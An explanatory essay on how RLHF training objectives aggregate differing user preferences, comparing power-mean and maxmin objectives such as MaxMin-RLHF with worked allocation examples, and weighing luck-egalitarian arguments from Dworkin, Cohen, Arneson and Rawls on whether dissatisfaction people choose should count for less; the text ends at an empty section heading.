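# Should AI Training Objectives Discount Dissatisfaction That People Choose?

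## How an egalitarian training objective responds to dissatisfied people

Much of an AI chatbot's behaviour comes from people comparing two answers to the same request and picking the one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The training objective is the quantity that this adjustment raises. Because people want different things, the objective has to combine their wishes by some rule, and several research groups have built rules that give extra weight to whoever is least satisfied.

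Someone who is hard to please tends to remain among the least satisfied, so a system trained on an egalitarian objective keeps directing effort to that person and does less for others. On one view, whether this is a fault depends on why the person is hard to please. Since the early 1980s, some political philosophers have held that justice requires compensating people for disadvantages they did not choose, but not for those they did. A training objective could in principle make the same distinction.

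### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set it out in three steps. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good examples of the task, which yields a reference model. Then come the comparisons. From them the developer fits a reward model, which assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to each answer $y$ to a request $x$. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

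$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, and a lead of one point makes the better answer the winner about 73% of the time. In the last step the developer trains the language model $\pi$ to produce answers with a high reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

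The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new model's answers differ from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

All of this assumes a single reward function behind everyone's choices. Suppose instead that the population contains groups, and that group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the feedback and has its own preference probabilities $p_u$. A single reward model then fits the weighted average $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, although the developer never decided to average the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much worse this model serves a group than a model trained for that group alone. The bound rises with the distance between the group's preferences and everyone else's.

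A pooled reward model can become much less accurate for a smaller group of users. In one test with equal numbers of users from two groups, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the larger group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws on voting theory to argue that a reward model that pools labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors is already an implicit aggregation rule. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the harm to minorities to how the objective is constructed, and regards repairs after deployment as treating symptoms. Total welfare is also lower than it could be. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social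 Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard RLHF settles at a point where these effects on welfare are zero only on average, so giving one source of feedback more weight may still raise overall welfare and giving another more weight may lower it.

### The power mean

A developer who wants to choose the rule openly has a convenient family to choose from. Let $s_i$ be the satisfaction of stakeholder $i$, that is, the number the objective assigns to how well an outcome meets that person's preferences, and let $w_i$ be positive weights that sum to one. The weighted power mean is

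$$M_p(s; w) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\, s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean $\prod_i s_i^{w_i}$, or Nash welfare. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that Nash welfare reduces the influence of people with very high values. In the limit as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the smallest $s_i$ matters, which gives the maxmin objective of maximising the minimum.

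How strongly does a given $p$ favour the worst-off? Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial s_i} = w_i \left(\frac{s_i}{M_p}\right)^{p-1}.$$

If two people have equal weights and one is a quarter as satisfied as the other, a small gain for either counts the same at $p = 1$. At $p = 0$, the gain counts four times as much if it goes to the less satisfied person, at $p = -1$ sixteen times, and at $p = -10$ about four million times. The objective therefore behaves almost like maxmin well before the limit.

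The family is less arbitrary than it looks, because *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) derives it from a short list of conditions. These include that a gain for anyone is an improvement (as long as everyone starts above zero), that people with equal weights are interchangeable, that people unaffected by a choice have no bearing on how the objective ranks the options, and that scaling everyone's satisfaction scales the total by the same factor. One more condition, that some transfer from the best-off to the worst-off does no harm, restricts $p$ to 1 or below.

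Within that range, the conditions do not settle which $p$ to use, so the choice depends on values. With $p \le 0$, welfare falls to zero whenever any one person's satisfaction does. This protects against Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being that gets so much out of resources that an average-maximiser would give it everything. But it also leads to what Cousins calls "minority rule", in which a group stuck at zero blocks every improvement that does not benefit that group. Counting every gain, even while somebody is at zero, requires $p > 0$, so no value of $p$ can do this and also provide the protection.

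The whole construction also depends on an assumption that Cousins states openly, which is that the planner judges situations only by their effect on each group's satisfaction. Two situations in which every group has the same satisfaction level therefore get the same score, whatever produced those levels. People who want chosen dissatisfaction to count for less reject that assumption, so no adjustment of $p$ will resolve their objection.

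### Ann, Ben and Cal

To see how a dissatisfied person affects the way training effort is divided, suppose Ann, Ben and Cal share twelve units of it, which could be hours of labelling or steps of fine-tuning. Ann and Ben each gain one point of satisfaction per unit, while Cal needs four units to gain one point. All three start at zero satisfaction and have equal weight.

| Objective | Units to Ann, Ben, Cal | Satisfaction of Ann, Ben, Cal | Average satisfaction |
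|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 2, 2, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| $p = -1$ | 3, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 |
| $p = 0$ | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 3 |
| $p = 1$ | 12 between Ann and Ben, 0 to Cal | for example 6, 6, 0 | 4 |

An even split gives each person four units of effort, which leaves Ann and Ben at 4 and Cal at 1, because a unit helps Cal only a quarter as much. At $p = -1$, a small gain for Cal counts sixteen times as much as the same gain for Ann. A unit therefore does four times as much good with Cal, and effort shifts to Cal until Cal has six units. At $p = 0$, a gain for Cal counts four times as much but takes four times as much effort, so the even split stands. At $p = 1$, equal gains count equally, and Cal gets nothing because each unit produces a larger gain for Ann or Ben.

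In general, if person $i$ needs $c_i$ units per point, the best allocation for $p < 1$ gives each person a share proportional to $c_i^{-p/(1-p)}$. When $p$ is negative, people who are harder to satisfy get more. When $p$ is zero, everyone gets the same amount, and when $p$ is positive, people who are harder to satisfy get less. At $p = 0.5$, for example, Cal would get 1.3 units and the others 5.3 each. The worry that a hard-to-please person captures the system therefore applies only to objectives with negative $p$.

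When $p$ is negative, the effect on Ann and Ben can be severe. If Cal needed ten units per point instead of four, Cal would get ten of the twelve units under maxmin, and everyone would have a satisfaction of 1. At $p = -1$, Cal would get about 7.4 units. As the number of units Cal needs per point grows without limit, Ann's and Ben's shares approach zero under any negative $p$, at a rate that depends on $p$.

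Neither maxmin nor the plain average is obviously right. Compared with the even split, maxmin halves Ann's and Ben's satisfaction to raise Cal's from 1 to 2. The plain average gives Cal nothing, solely because Cal is harder to satisfy.

### MaxMin-RLHF and its successors

The best-known system at the maxmin end is the one that Chakraborty and colleagues built in 2024. It starts from comparisons that carry an annotator's identity but no group label. The algorithm sets up a fixed number of reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's choices, refits every model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. Then the language model enters a loop. On each pass the algorithm computes every group's expected reward under the current model, finds the lowest, and takes one training step towards that group's reward alone, with the usual penalty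 for drift. Once the step has lifted that group above another, the next step serves the other one. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small and now very old model, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maxmin version produced reviews that were both positive and short.

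The larger experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. The headline 33% improvement for minority groups matches the result on one of the three datasets, where the minority's win rate against the untuned model was 60% under maxmin and 45% under ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one imbalance. The same comparison gives relative improvements of 22% and 23% on the other two datasets. Majority groups lost little or nothing. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful, but the gains for minorities are much larger.

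Both experiments are easy cases because one answer can please both groups. For example, a review can be cheerful and short. Ann, Ben and Cal, however, compete for a fixed budget, so maxmin can only give one of them more by giving another less.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) later found that the method falls short of its own aim when the minority is small. They reran the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, and the group needed roughly 20% of the data before it came near parity. A reward model that learns from a handful of people estimates their preferences poorly, and optimising hard for a wrong estimate does little for the worst-off group. Their remedy learns the traits that groups share from everyone's data and learns only the differences separately, which raised win rates by up to 20%.

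*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared three rules for training small models to match the survey answers of different countries or American demographic groups. The rules used the average reward, the minimum reward, or an adaptive method that keeps a running record of each group's reward and shifts weight towards groups with a poor record. The adaptive rule belongs to a family closely related to the power means, but which averages exponentials of the rewards instead of powers. It improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and usually beat even the minimum rule on that score. The minimum rule trains on one group at a time, so it discards what the model could have learned from the other groups' rewards, and progress can stall once the bottom group improves. The exceptions included one ranking task in which the minimum rule left the worst-off group slightly better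 off (0.294 against 0.285) but the average clearly lower (0.434 against 0.499). Each "group" in the study was another model's predictions of survey answers, so the training did not measure any living person's satisfaction.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small change in $p$ can produce a very different policy. It presents a method for computing a short menu of policies, rather than picking one $p$, so that at every $p$ from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy on the menu comes close to the best achievable. In a simulated disaster-relief problem with twelve clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy guaranteed about 71% of the best achievable value across this range, and a menu of four guaranteed 99.8%. Ten policies were enough to come close to the best in every task tested, including a taxi simulation and the scheduling of health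 workers' calls to mothers in India. None of the tasks involved language models.

Asking a language model for the answer does not work well either. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 series of two-option dilemmas and searched for the power mean that best fitted each model's choices. In the disaster scenario, the searches gave roughly utilitarian results when they started at the utilitarian end and more egalitarian results when they started at the egalitarian end.

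Two further systems use the same mathematics for other purposes. *GTAlign* (2025) trains on the geometric mean of one user's welfare and the model's own, so it does not weigh one person's welfare against another's. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a power-mean objective to decide whose feedback to collect when human labels are scarce and an AI simulator fills in the rest. In that paper, "utility" means how accurately the training labels represent a person's preferences, not how much the person likes the result. The method scores each possible question by multiplying the expected gain in accuracy, a priority weight that the developer sets for the person, and a factor that grows as the person's current utility falls. When it was used to choose a fifth of the comparisons for human labeling, the trained models recovered 75% to 86% of the gap between training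 on simulated labels alone and training on true labels alone.

The developer's weight is the only part of these systems that could reflect a judgement about a person rather than a measurement of their satisfaction. Ding and colleagues also prove that its influence is limited. If a single allocation does best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative exponent makes that allocation win whatever the weights. In the example, the maxmin allocation would stay at 2, 2 and 8 even if the developer cut Cal's weight to a tenth of Ann's.

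### Why Cal might be hard to satisfy

So far, all we know about Cal is that each one-point gain takes four units. The reasons could be very different. Cal may be blind and need every table and diagram in a form that a screen reader can read. Cal may have grown up with a language in which little text exists, so the model needs more training to give good answers. Cal may have spent years cultivating a taste for a style of prose that the model rarely produces. Or Cal may hold a religious conviction, have thought hard about it, and want answers about food, money and medicine to respect it.

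Cal may also not be especially dissatisfied. Inconsistent answers can have the same effect as high standards. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences, as the reward model represents them, are most spread out across possible answers. If careless labelling makes a group's preferences look more spread out than they are, a maxmin objective could end up optimizing for noise.

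The other possibility is that Cal exaggerates. Suppose Cal needs one unit per point, like Ann and Ben, but persuades the system that the figure is four. Maxmin then gives Cal eight units, which produce a true satisfaction of 8 instead of the 4 Cal would have had by being honest. The lie gains Cal two extra units at $p = -1$ and none at $p = 0$. Noise and exaggeration are both measurement errors, so developers have reason to remove them from the data without appealing to a theory of justice.

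Dissatisfaction that comes from disability, upbringing, taste or conviction is harder to handle, because it is real. The standard tool for sorting such cases is Ronald Dworkin's 1981 distinction between brute luck and option luck. Brute luck is luck that a person could not have avoided, such as blindness from birth, while option luck follows from a risk that the person could have declined, such as a lost bet. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), luck egalitarians want to remove inequalities that arise from brute luck and leave those from option luck in place.

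Cal's case fits the distinction only in part. A disability is usually brute luck, unless it resulted from a risk Cal freely ran. The cultivated taste is an expensive taste, meaning a preference that takes more resources than usual to bring its holder to an ordinary level of satisfaction. A taste can be expensive whatever its origin, so the term would also cover one that Cal's parents instilled, even though Cal took no gamble in acquiring it.

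Whether Cal is responsible for the inherited taste depends on what responsibility requires. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* distinguishes a choice reading, on which people are responsible for the results of their choices, from a control reading, on which they are responsible for what they control or once controlled. Cal never chose the taste, but if Cal could have unlearned it at some point, the control reading makes Cal responsible, while the choice reading may not. The conviction is an even harder case, because Cal affirms it and would be offended to hear it called bad luck, yet may feel no more able to drop it than to drop a belief about arithmetic.

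A responsibility filter is any rule that makes an objective respond less to dissatisfaction for which the stakeholder is responsible. It would give full weight to a claim based on Cal's blindness and less weight to one based on Cal's cultivated taste. Whether it would discount inherited tastes and convictions depends on the theory behind the filter. The proposal answers Ann and Ben, who might complain that they are worse off because of a preference Cal deliberately acquired, while still responding to people whom the plain average would leave dissatisfied. It also needs information that none of the systems above collects, because they record which answer somebody preferred but not how they came to prefer it.

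No one seems to have built a training system with a responsibility filter, though the evidence for that is thin. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, found no earlier work that implemented luck egalitarianism, and noted that a system that did so would need levels of luck as inputs. A single query to a preprint server in December 2026 returned nine papers on fairness and philosophy, dated 2012 to 2022, and none described such a training system. The query did not cover the wider web or the news, and a company could have built one without publishing it.

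The closest related work is in research on fair decisions. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) turns luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity into a formula, which requires that people who rank equally in effort among those who share their circumstances face the same distribution of outcomes. In its hiring example, years of education stand for effort and gender for circumstance. A woman can then have better prospects than a man with similar schooling if her years of education rank higher among the women than his do among the men. The formula governs how an employer treats applicants and does not include anyone's satisfaction with an AI system.

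## The case for discounting dissatisfaction that people could have avoided

Ann and Ben could make two complaints about a maxmin objective that gives Cal eight of the twelve units. They could call it wasteful, because the same effort would produce more satisfaction elsewhere, or unfair to them, because Cal could have avoided being so hard to satisfy. If Cal were hard to satisfy because of blindness, the complaint about waste would still apply, but the complaint about unfairness would not. A responsibility filter would address the complaint about unfairness.

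The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, separates the two by comparing two people who each need twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market. The other has kidney failure and needs dialysis. If helping either of them costs everybody else the same, someone could object to paying for the dialysis because it may lower total welfare, but not on grounds of equality, since keeping the total high at a sick person's expense does not make the distribution more equal. Equality does support an objection to paying for the groceries, because the shopper could easily have avoided the cost and is passing it on to others, which Cohen regards as a form of exploitation.

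This gives egalitarians a reason of their own to reject equality of welfare. A rule that brings everyone to the same level, whatever caused the shortfall, makes some people bear burdens that others could have avoided, which is itself unfair. Egalitarians should therefore compensate only for shortfalls that do not result from people's choices. "Welfare" here can mean either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences, and the second is close to what a training objective is meant to measure.

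Raising $p$ would reduce the waste, but it would take effort away from Cal whether Cal is blind or merely extravagant.

The weak part of the argument is the Fortnum's example, because the shopper is lazy as well as expensive to satisfy. A reader might refuse to subsidise him because they disapprove of his laziness, in which case the example is no evidence about choice itself.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

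The philosopher Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, gives three examples in which nobody is necessarily at fault. Two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources gamble for high stakes, and one ends up poor. Two people have the same prospects, but one looks after her own interests and the other devotes herself to saving the whales. One person cultivates an expensive preference that is no better than the one it replaces, and another does not. Arneson thinks it would be wrong to insist on equal welfare in any of these cases, because one person's lower welfare results from voluntary choice.

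On this view, people should have equal opportunity for welfare. We can picture each person at the start of adult life facing a tree of choices, in which every branch leads to possible outcomes and then to further choices. Each path through the tree is a possible life with an expected total of preference satisfaction. Two people have equivalent trees if their best paths have the same expected value, and so do their second-best paths, their third-best paths and so on.

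Equivalent decision trees are of little use to someone who can't see where the options lead, or who lacks the self-control to stick to a good one. Arneson therefore asks for options that are *effectively* equivalent. Options meet this standard if people are equally able to handle them, if better options exactly make up for a lesser ability, or if the person is responsible for having the lesser ability. In his view, once people have had such options, later inequalities are acceptable if they result from voluntary choice or negligence. In a 1995 postscript, he compares the adjustment for ability to guardrails at a cliff edge, which save some inattentive visitors but do nothing for alert ones.

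The postscript also corrects Arneson's earlier claim that under equal opportunity, any remaining inequality is within people's control. Two people can have equal prospects and make equally prudent choices, and lightning can still strike one of them. A stricter version of the principle requires that people who behave as prudently as one could reasonably expect reach the same level of welfare, rather than only start with the same prospects.

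A filter built on this principle would have to consider what alternatives a person had and how able they were to use them. If two people drifted into the same expensive taste but only one could see where the habit was leading, the filter might have to discount their dissatisfaction differently. Arneson concedes that real institutions would be "staggeringly ignorant" of such facts and may have to use people's shares of resources as a rough proxy. His claim is about what equality would require of an institution that knew the facts.

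### Forestalling and unlearning

Cohen asks whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. For an expensive taste, this means asking whether the person could have avoided developing it and whether they could now unlearn it.

| Could the person have forestalled the taste? | Could they unlearn it now? | What justice requires of others |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Compensation |
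| No | Yes | A subsidy for the effort of unlearning it, or compensation if that is cheaper |
| Yes | Yes or no | Nothing |

The table applies Cohen's general rule for disadvantages. His sentence about tastes is looser because it joins the two tests with "and/or". A taste that someone acquired in childhood but could now drop therefore counts both as one they are responsible for and as one they are not.

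The middle row is hard to apply to a training objective, because training changes a model's answers and can't help Cal enjoy different ones. But Arneson allows that people who could now change a preference that takes more resources to satisfy should still get at least enough compensation to be as satisfied as others if they did adapt. Suppose Cal could adapt to need two units per point of satisfaction instead of four. A maxmin objective could then treat Cal as needing two, which gives Cal six units and Ann and Ben three each. Cal would have a satisfaction of 1.5 without adapting and 3 after adapting, the same as Ann and Ben.

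Louis is the standard example of someone who could have avoided developing an expensive taste. He needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare because he taught himself to want them. Dworkin (1981) invented Louis in *What Is Equality?* and used him to argue that egalitarians should equalise resources instead of welfare. Cohen thinks the example supports a smaller change. Egalitarians can refuse to compensate Louis because he chose to develop his taste, without refusing everyone who has expensive tastes. Knight (2013) points out in *Luck Egalitarianism* that Arneson's principle avoids the problem in the same way, since it does not compensate people for how their choices turn out.

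Suppose Cal is like Louis and once needed one unit per point, as Ann and Ben do. A maxmin objective with a complete filter would still treat Cal as needing one unit per point, so each person would get four units. Ann and Ben would have a satisfaction of 4, and Cal would have 1. Cal's acquired taste would therefore lower Cal's satisfaction and leave Ann's and Ben's unchanged.

In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. If equality were only about resources, Paul would have no complaint, because he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. But Paul hates fishing and could not have helped it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres. Cohen suggests that fishing is cheaper because many people fish and few take pictures, so makers of fishing gear benefit from economies of scale.

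Cal is in much the same position as Paul if the extra effort is needed because Cal grew up speaking a language in which little text exists. The amount of extra effort then depends on how many other people write in the language, which Cal cannot control. A filter that discounted every preference that takes extra effort to satisfy would treat Cal like Louis in this case, whereas one that followed Cohen would give Cal's dissatisfaction full weight.

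Full weight under a maxmin objective still gives Cal eight units and Ann and Ben two each. Cohen's principle does not settle whether that is too much. He calls it a "weak" claim because it identifies what people should have equally but allows other values to limit how far anyone pursues that equality. A developer could accept that Cal has a just claim to extra help and still choose a higher $p$ to protect total satisfaction.

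Refusing to compensate Louis does not imply that he did anything wrong. Cohen says that someone who deliberately develops an expensive taste need not deserve criticism, because there are many reasons to want one and the decision is that person's own business. But other people do not have to pay for it. A filter may therefore withhold the extra effort that an egalitarian objective would otherwise direct to Cal, but the argument gives no reason to take away Cal's ordinary share.

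A crude filter could easily penalize Cal by mistake just for having the taste. At $p = 0$ everyone already gets four units, so Cal's taste doesn't reduce what Ann and Ben get. If the developer halved Cal's weight anyway, Cal would get only 2.4 units.

### Jude and the limits of welfare

Cohen disagrees with Arneson about what people should have equal access to. His first example is Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is so cheerful that he has plenty of opportunity for happiness without a wheelchair. Cohen thinks egalitarians would still give him one, without first asking how happy he was. Another example is a man who can move his arms but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. He lacks no physical ability, so the reason for giving him the medicine must be his welfare.

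Cohen therefore counts both resources and welfare as forms of advantage, and calls his principle equal access to advantage. He prefers "access" to "opportunity" because a person may lack the strength or skill to get something that is formally open to them. In the postscript, Arneson replies that the Tiny Tim objection applies only to theories on which a person's own attitudes determine how well their life is going. An objective conception of welfare could count Tim's lack of mobility as a loss even if he does not mind it.

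Either answer is awkward for training objectives that measure satisfaction through people's preferences. A blind user who has come to expect little might give high ratings to poor image descriptions. Those ratings would make the user appear well served, so the objective would give no extra priority to helping them, whether or not it discounted dissatisfaction that people are responsible for.

Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, tests the principle from the opposite direction. He began with very modest desires. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights, and now he needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, though still less than other people. Suppose Jude takes Cal's place and there are twelve units to share. He used to need a quarter of a unit per point and now needs half a unit, while Ann and Ben each need one unit per point.

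| Rule | Units to Ann, Ben, Jude | Satisfaction of Ann, Ben, Jude |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Jude to his old, cheaper tastes | 5.3, 5.3, 1.3 | 5.3, 5.3, 2.7 |
| Give everyone equal satisfaction | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 |
| Give everyone equal units | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 8 |

On Cohen's reading, equal opportunity for welfare leads to the first row, because Jude did not have to become a lover of bullfights. Cohen rejects that result. If Jude gets the money to travel to Spain, he will still have fewer resources than other people and the same welfare, so it is hard to see whom he has wronged. But Cohen also rejects the last row, because he thinks it is reasonable to ask Jude to accept less than an equal share when he is so easy to satisfy. The middle row fits both judgements, although Cohen gives no formula for choosing it.

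Cohen is uneasy that his theory handles Jude only because it counts two unlike things as advantage, since he cannot say systematically how to weigh one against the other. Still, the example shows that a filter based only on whether someone cultivated a preference would wrongly discount Jude, who takes less effort than anyone else. To avoid this, the objective would also need to account for how much effort each person already receives, which satisfaction scores do not record.

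### How large the discount should be

The argument so far treats every taste as either chosen or unchosen. Critics might object that this involves political philosophy in the problem of free will, and Cohen accepts that it may. He calls that "just tough luck" and sees no reason to abandon the argument. Arneson says that if determinism is true and rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equality of welfare. In that case, the filter would have no dissatisfaction to discount.

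Cohen softens the problem by treating genuine choice as a matter of degree. The more relevant information someone had when choosing, the less they can complain about the result. He adds that no aspect of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. If both points are right, a filter should never reduce a person's weight to zero on grounds of responsibility, and the last row of the table of tests is a simplification. Cohen warns that the answers will not always be so simple.

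Cohen's criticism of the philosopher John Rawls also supports a partial discount. Rawls argued against rewarding effort because nobody can separate the part that deserves credit from the part that comes from fortunate talents. Yet he would hold people fully responsible for tastes that, in his own words, they had only "some part in forming". Cohen replies that the difficulty of measuring someone's share of the credit is a poor reason to set it at zero. That difficulty is also a poor reason to set responsibility at 100% as soon as a filter detects some choice.

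People can also choose a taste without choosing how hard it will be to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* describes a woman who cultivates a love of driving when petrol is cheap and seems likely to stay cheap. The price then soars, which the entry calls "bad price luck". Cal could be in the same position after learning to enjoy a style that one version of a chatbot produced readily and the next version rarely produces. If the forestall test covers only the taste, Cal counts as responsible. The test gives a better answer if it depends on whether Cal could have foreseen that the style would become hard to get.

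People may not have to bear all the bad consequences of their choices, even the foreseeable ones. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, argue that every theory of this kind needs a "principle of stakes", which says which consequences of a choice the chooser has to bear. They discuss three candidates: all the consequences that happen to follow, only those the person deserves, or those that it would be best for society to have the person bear. Their example is Agnes, who is hurt while rescuing a neighbour from a fire. She chose to take the risk, but under the second and third principles she would probably get her medical costs back. In the case of a cultivated taste, the first principle would leave Cal at 1 point while Ann and Ben have 4. The other two might allow Cal more, depending on why Cal took up the taste and what good came of it. Without such a principle, the distinction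 between choice and luck cannot determine how large the discount should be.

### Preferences that are offensive rather than expensive

Egalitarians also refuse to compensate some people because of what they want. Cohen agrees with Rawls that pleasure in discriminating against others should not count in a calculation of justice, and says that someone who favours equality of welfare should switch to "equality of inoffensive welfare". Dworkin considers a bigot who is unhappy that black people have as much as white people. He says a just society would not give the bigot extra goods to make up for this, because the attitude itself is wrong by the standard of equality, even if the bigot is sincere, reflective and not wicked.

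A developer who treated this test and the responsibility test as the same would misapply both. Someone may have absorbed a racial prejudice in childhood and be unable to get rid of it. A responsibility filter would give that person's dissatisfaction full weight, so excluding it requires a separate rule about content. Louis's love of claret harms nobody, so a rule about content would not exclude it.

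Even together, the two rules miss some preferences that seem out of place. In Dworkin's example, Charles is deeply upset when the government builds a dam that wipes out a small fish, the snail darter. He did not cultivate his concern for endangered species, and the concern is not offensive. Dworkin still denies that equality requires compensating Charles for his disappointment, because his preference is about the world at large rather than his own life. On Dworkin's view, Charles should have an equal vote and an equal chance to argue his case. Arneson likewise counts only self-interested preferences towards a person's welfare. A comparable case in training would be a user who is content with the answers they receive but unhappy about those other people receive.

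### Does the history of a preference matter?

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whose objections Cohen discusses at length, thinks a person's claim on others is equally strong whether they took up an interest deliberately or came to it through chance encounters. The claim is weaker, in his view, because the person might never have had the interest, which suggests that it is not among the things that matter most in a human life. If Scanlon is right, a developer could rank interests by urgency without knowing how anyone acquired them, and would treat Louis's claret and Paul's photography the same way.

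Cohen imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now get rid of. One took it up knowing what it would cost. The other acquired it without realizing, or before it became expensive for unforeseeable reasons. Cohen would help the first out of charity and the second as a matter of justice, but his paper offers little further argument for readers who don't share this intuition. His second objection to Scanlon's ranking is that an interest isn't minor just because a person might have lacked it. Some people have no interest in religion, for example, yet the claims of religious believers seem urgent.

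Cohen also changed his own principle after Scanlon pointed out how odd it would be to compensate believers for the guilt that their religion makes them feel. Most believers did not choose their religion, so the original principle, which covered disadvantages that do not trace back to a person's choice, seemed to require compensating them. Cohen added a second condition, that the person would choose to be without the disadvantage, and held that justice requires compensation only if both are met. Believers who think they ought to feel guilty would not choose to be rid of the guilt, so justice does not require compensating them for it.

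The condition excludes only costs that are part of the commitment. A poor believer who has to make a pilgrimage can still ask for help with the fare, because the expense isn't part of what makes the journey worthwhile. Most people who love Alban Berg's music would also be glad if it were cheaper to perform.

If Cal was raised with the conviction, the extra effort needed to give Cal suitable answers about food and medicine is like the pilgrim's fare, and Cal's dissatisfaction with unsuitable answers counts in full. But if the same conviction makes Cal feel guilty about consulting a machine at all, and Cal thinks the guilt is right, there is nothing in that discontent for the objective to compensate.

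Cohen even suggests that it might be right to build a concert hall for Berg lovers who have turned down an offer to train them out of their taste. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that people who can unlearn a taste should expect help only with unlearning it. Knight recounts that by 2004 Cohen had come to think it unreasonable to expect people to act against their own judgement of what is valuable.

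## The case for holding people to every aim they endorse

Cohen was willing to consider paying for a concert hall for lovers of Alban Berg's music because they stand behind their taste. Rawls and Dworkin would have the music lovers pay for it themselves, Rawls because people can revise their aims and Dworkin because nobody can sensibly treat an aim they endorse as bad luck. Neither reason depends on how a person came to have the aim, so a responsibility filter built on either would discount Paul's complaint about the price of photography as well as Louis's about the price of claret.

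### Rawls's division of responsibility

In a passage Cohen quotes, Rawls compares two people, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. With equal incomes, the second will be much less satisfied. Rawls argues that citizens help form their preferences, and that anyone who thinks it unreasonable to hold them responsible seems to regard them as "passive carriers of desires". People with cheap tastes have presumably adjusted their wants over the years to the income they could expect. It would be unfair to leave them with less because others did not.

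Rawls divides responsibility between society, which has to secure basic liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of all-purpose means such as income, and individuals, who have to fit their aims to that share. Once shares are fair, a strong desire gives nobody a claim to more. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly one group objects to another's worship.

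A developer who followed Rawls would set a fair share of effort for each person and ignore how satisfied people end up. If fair shares are equal, Ann, Ben and Cal get four units each, whatever Cal wants, and nobody has to investigate Cal's past. In this example, the objective with $p = 0$ divides effort the same way, though for an unrelated reason.

Rawls's assumptions limit how far a developer can use this argument. He sets aside special medical needs and assumes that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, so the argument does not cover Cal's blindness. He also expects people to adapt to a share they can foresee, but chatbot users rarely know how much effort the developer puts into serving people like them, and that amount may change with the next version. Finally, he applies the argument only to a society's main institutions and leaves open how to compare people's situations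 elsewhere.

Cohen complains that Rawls treats effort and taste unequally. How serious this complaint is depends on what Rawls meant when he wrote that abilities and circumstances "influence" the effort people make. Nozick took him to mean that they wholly determine it. In that case nobody deserves credit for working hard, and it is hard to see how people could be responsible for their tastes either. Cohen thinks Nozick misread the passage by leaving out the part where Rawls gives a practical reason. On the milder reading, people are partly responsible for both their effort and their tastes, and only the difference in how Rawls treats the two needs explaining.

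*Justice and Solidarity* (2015) argues that an acceptable conception of personal responsibility depends on a theory of justice and so cannot limit one, and it uses Rawls's theory to illustrate this. On this reading, Rawls does not need to measure anyone's responsibility for effort or taste. Fair rules come first, and then hard workers can claim only what the rules promise them, and people with expensive tastes can claim only their share. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that Rawls can no longer appeal to a lack of foresight or self-discipline in people with expensive tastes, because someone with plenty of both would get the same share.

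### Jack, Jill and the meaning of a low score

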